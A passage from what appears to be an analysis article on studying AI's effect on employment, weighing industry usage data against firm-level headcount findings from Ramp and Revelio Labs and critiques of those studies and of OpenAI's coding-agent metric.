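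This argument is strong for research on how people use AI, and a blanket refusal to work with companies would leave the field to their least critical partners. It is weaker for research on job losses because, as Mishkin pointed out, usage data don't show how an employer reorganises its work. Firms that don't build AI models hold some of the evidence on employers. The expense management company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, for instance, found that intensive adopters of AI increased their headcount by 10 to 12 per cent compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly.

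Windfall Trust warns that those firms may simply have taken business from competitors. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard suggested that growing firms may also start spending on AI along with many other things. Outsiders can also find faults in the companies' own studies without seeing the private data. When OpenAI measured the shift to coding agents by the amount of text its models processed, Windfall Trust objected that more text does not mean more work done.
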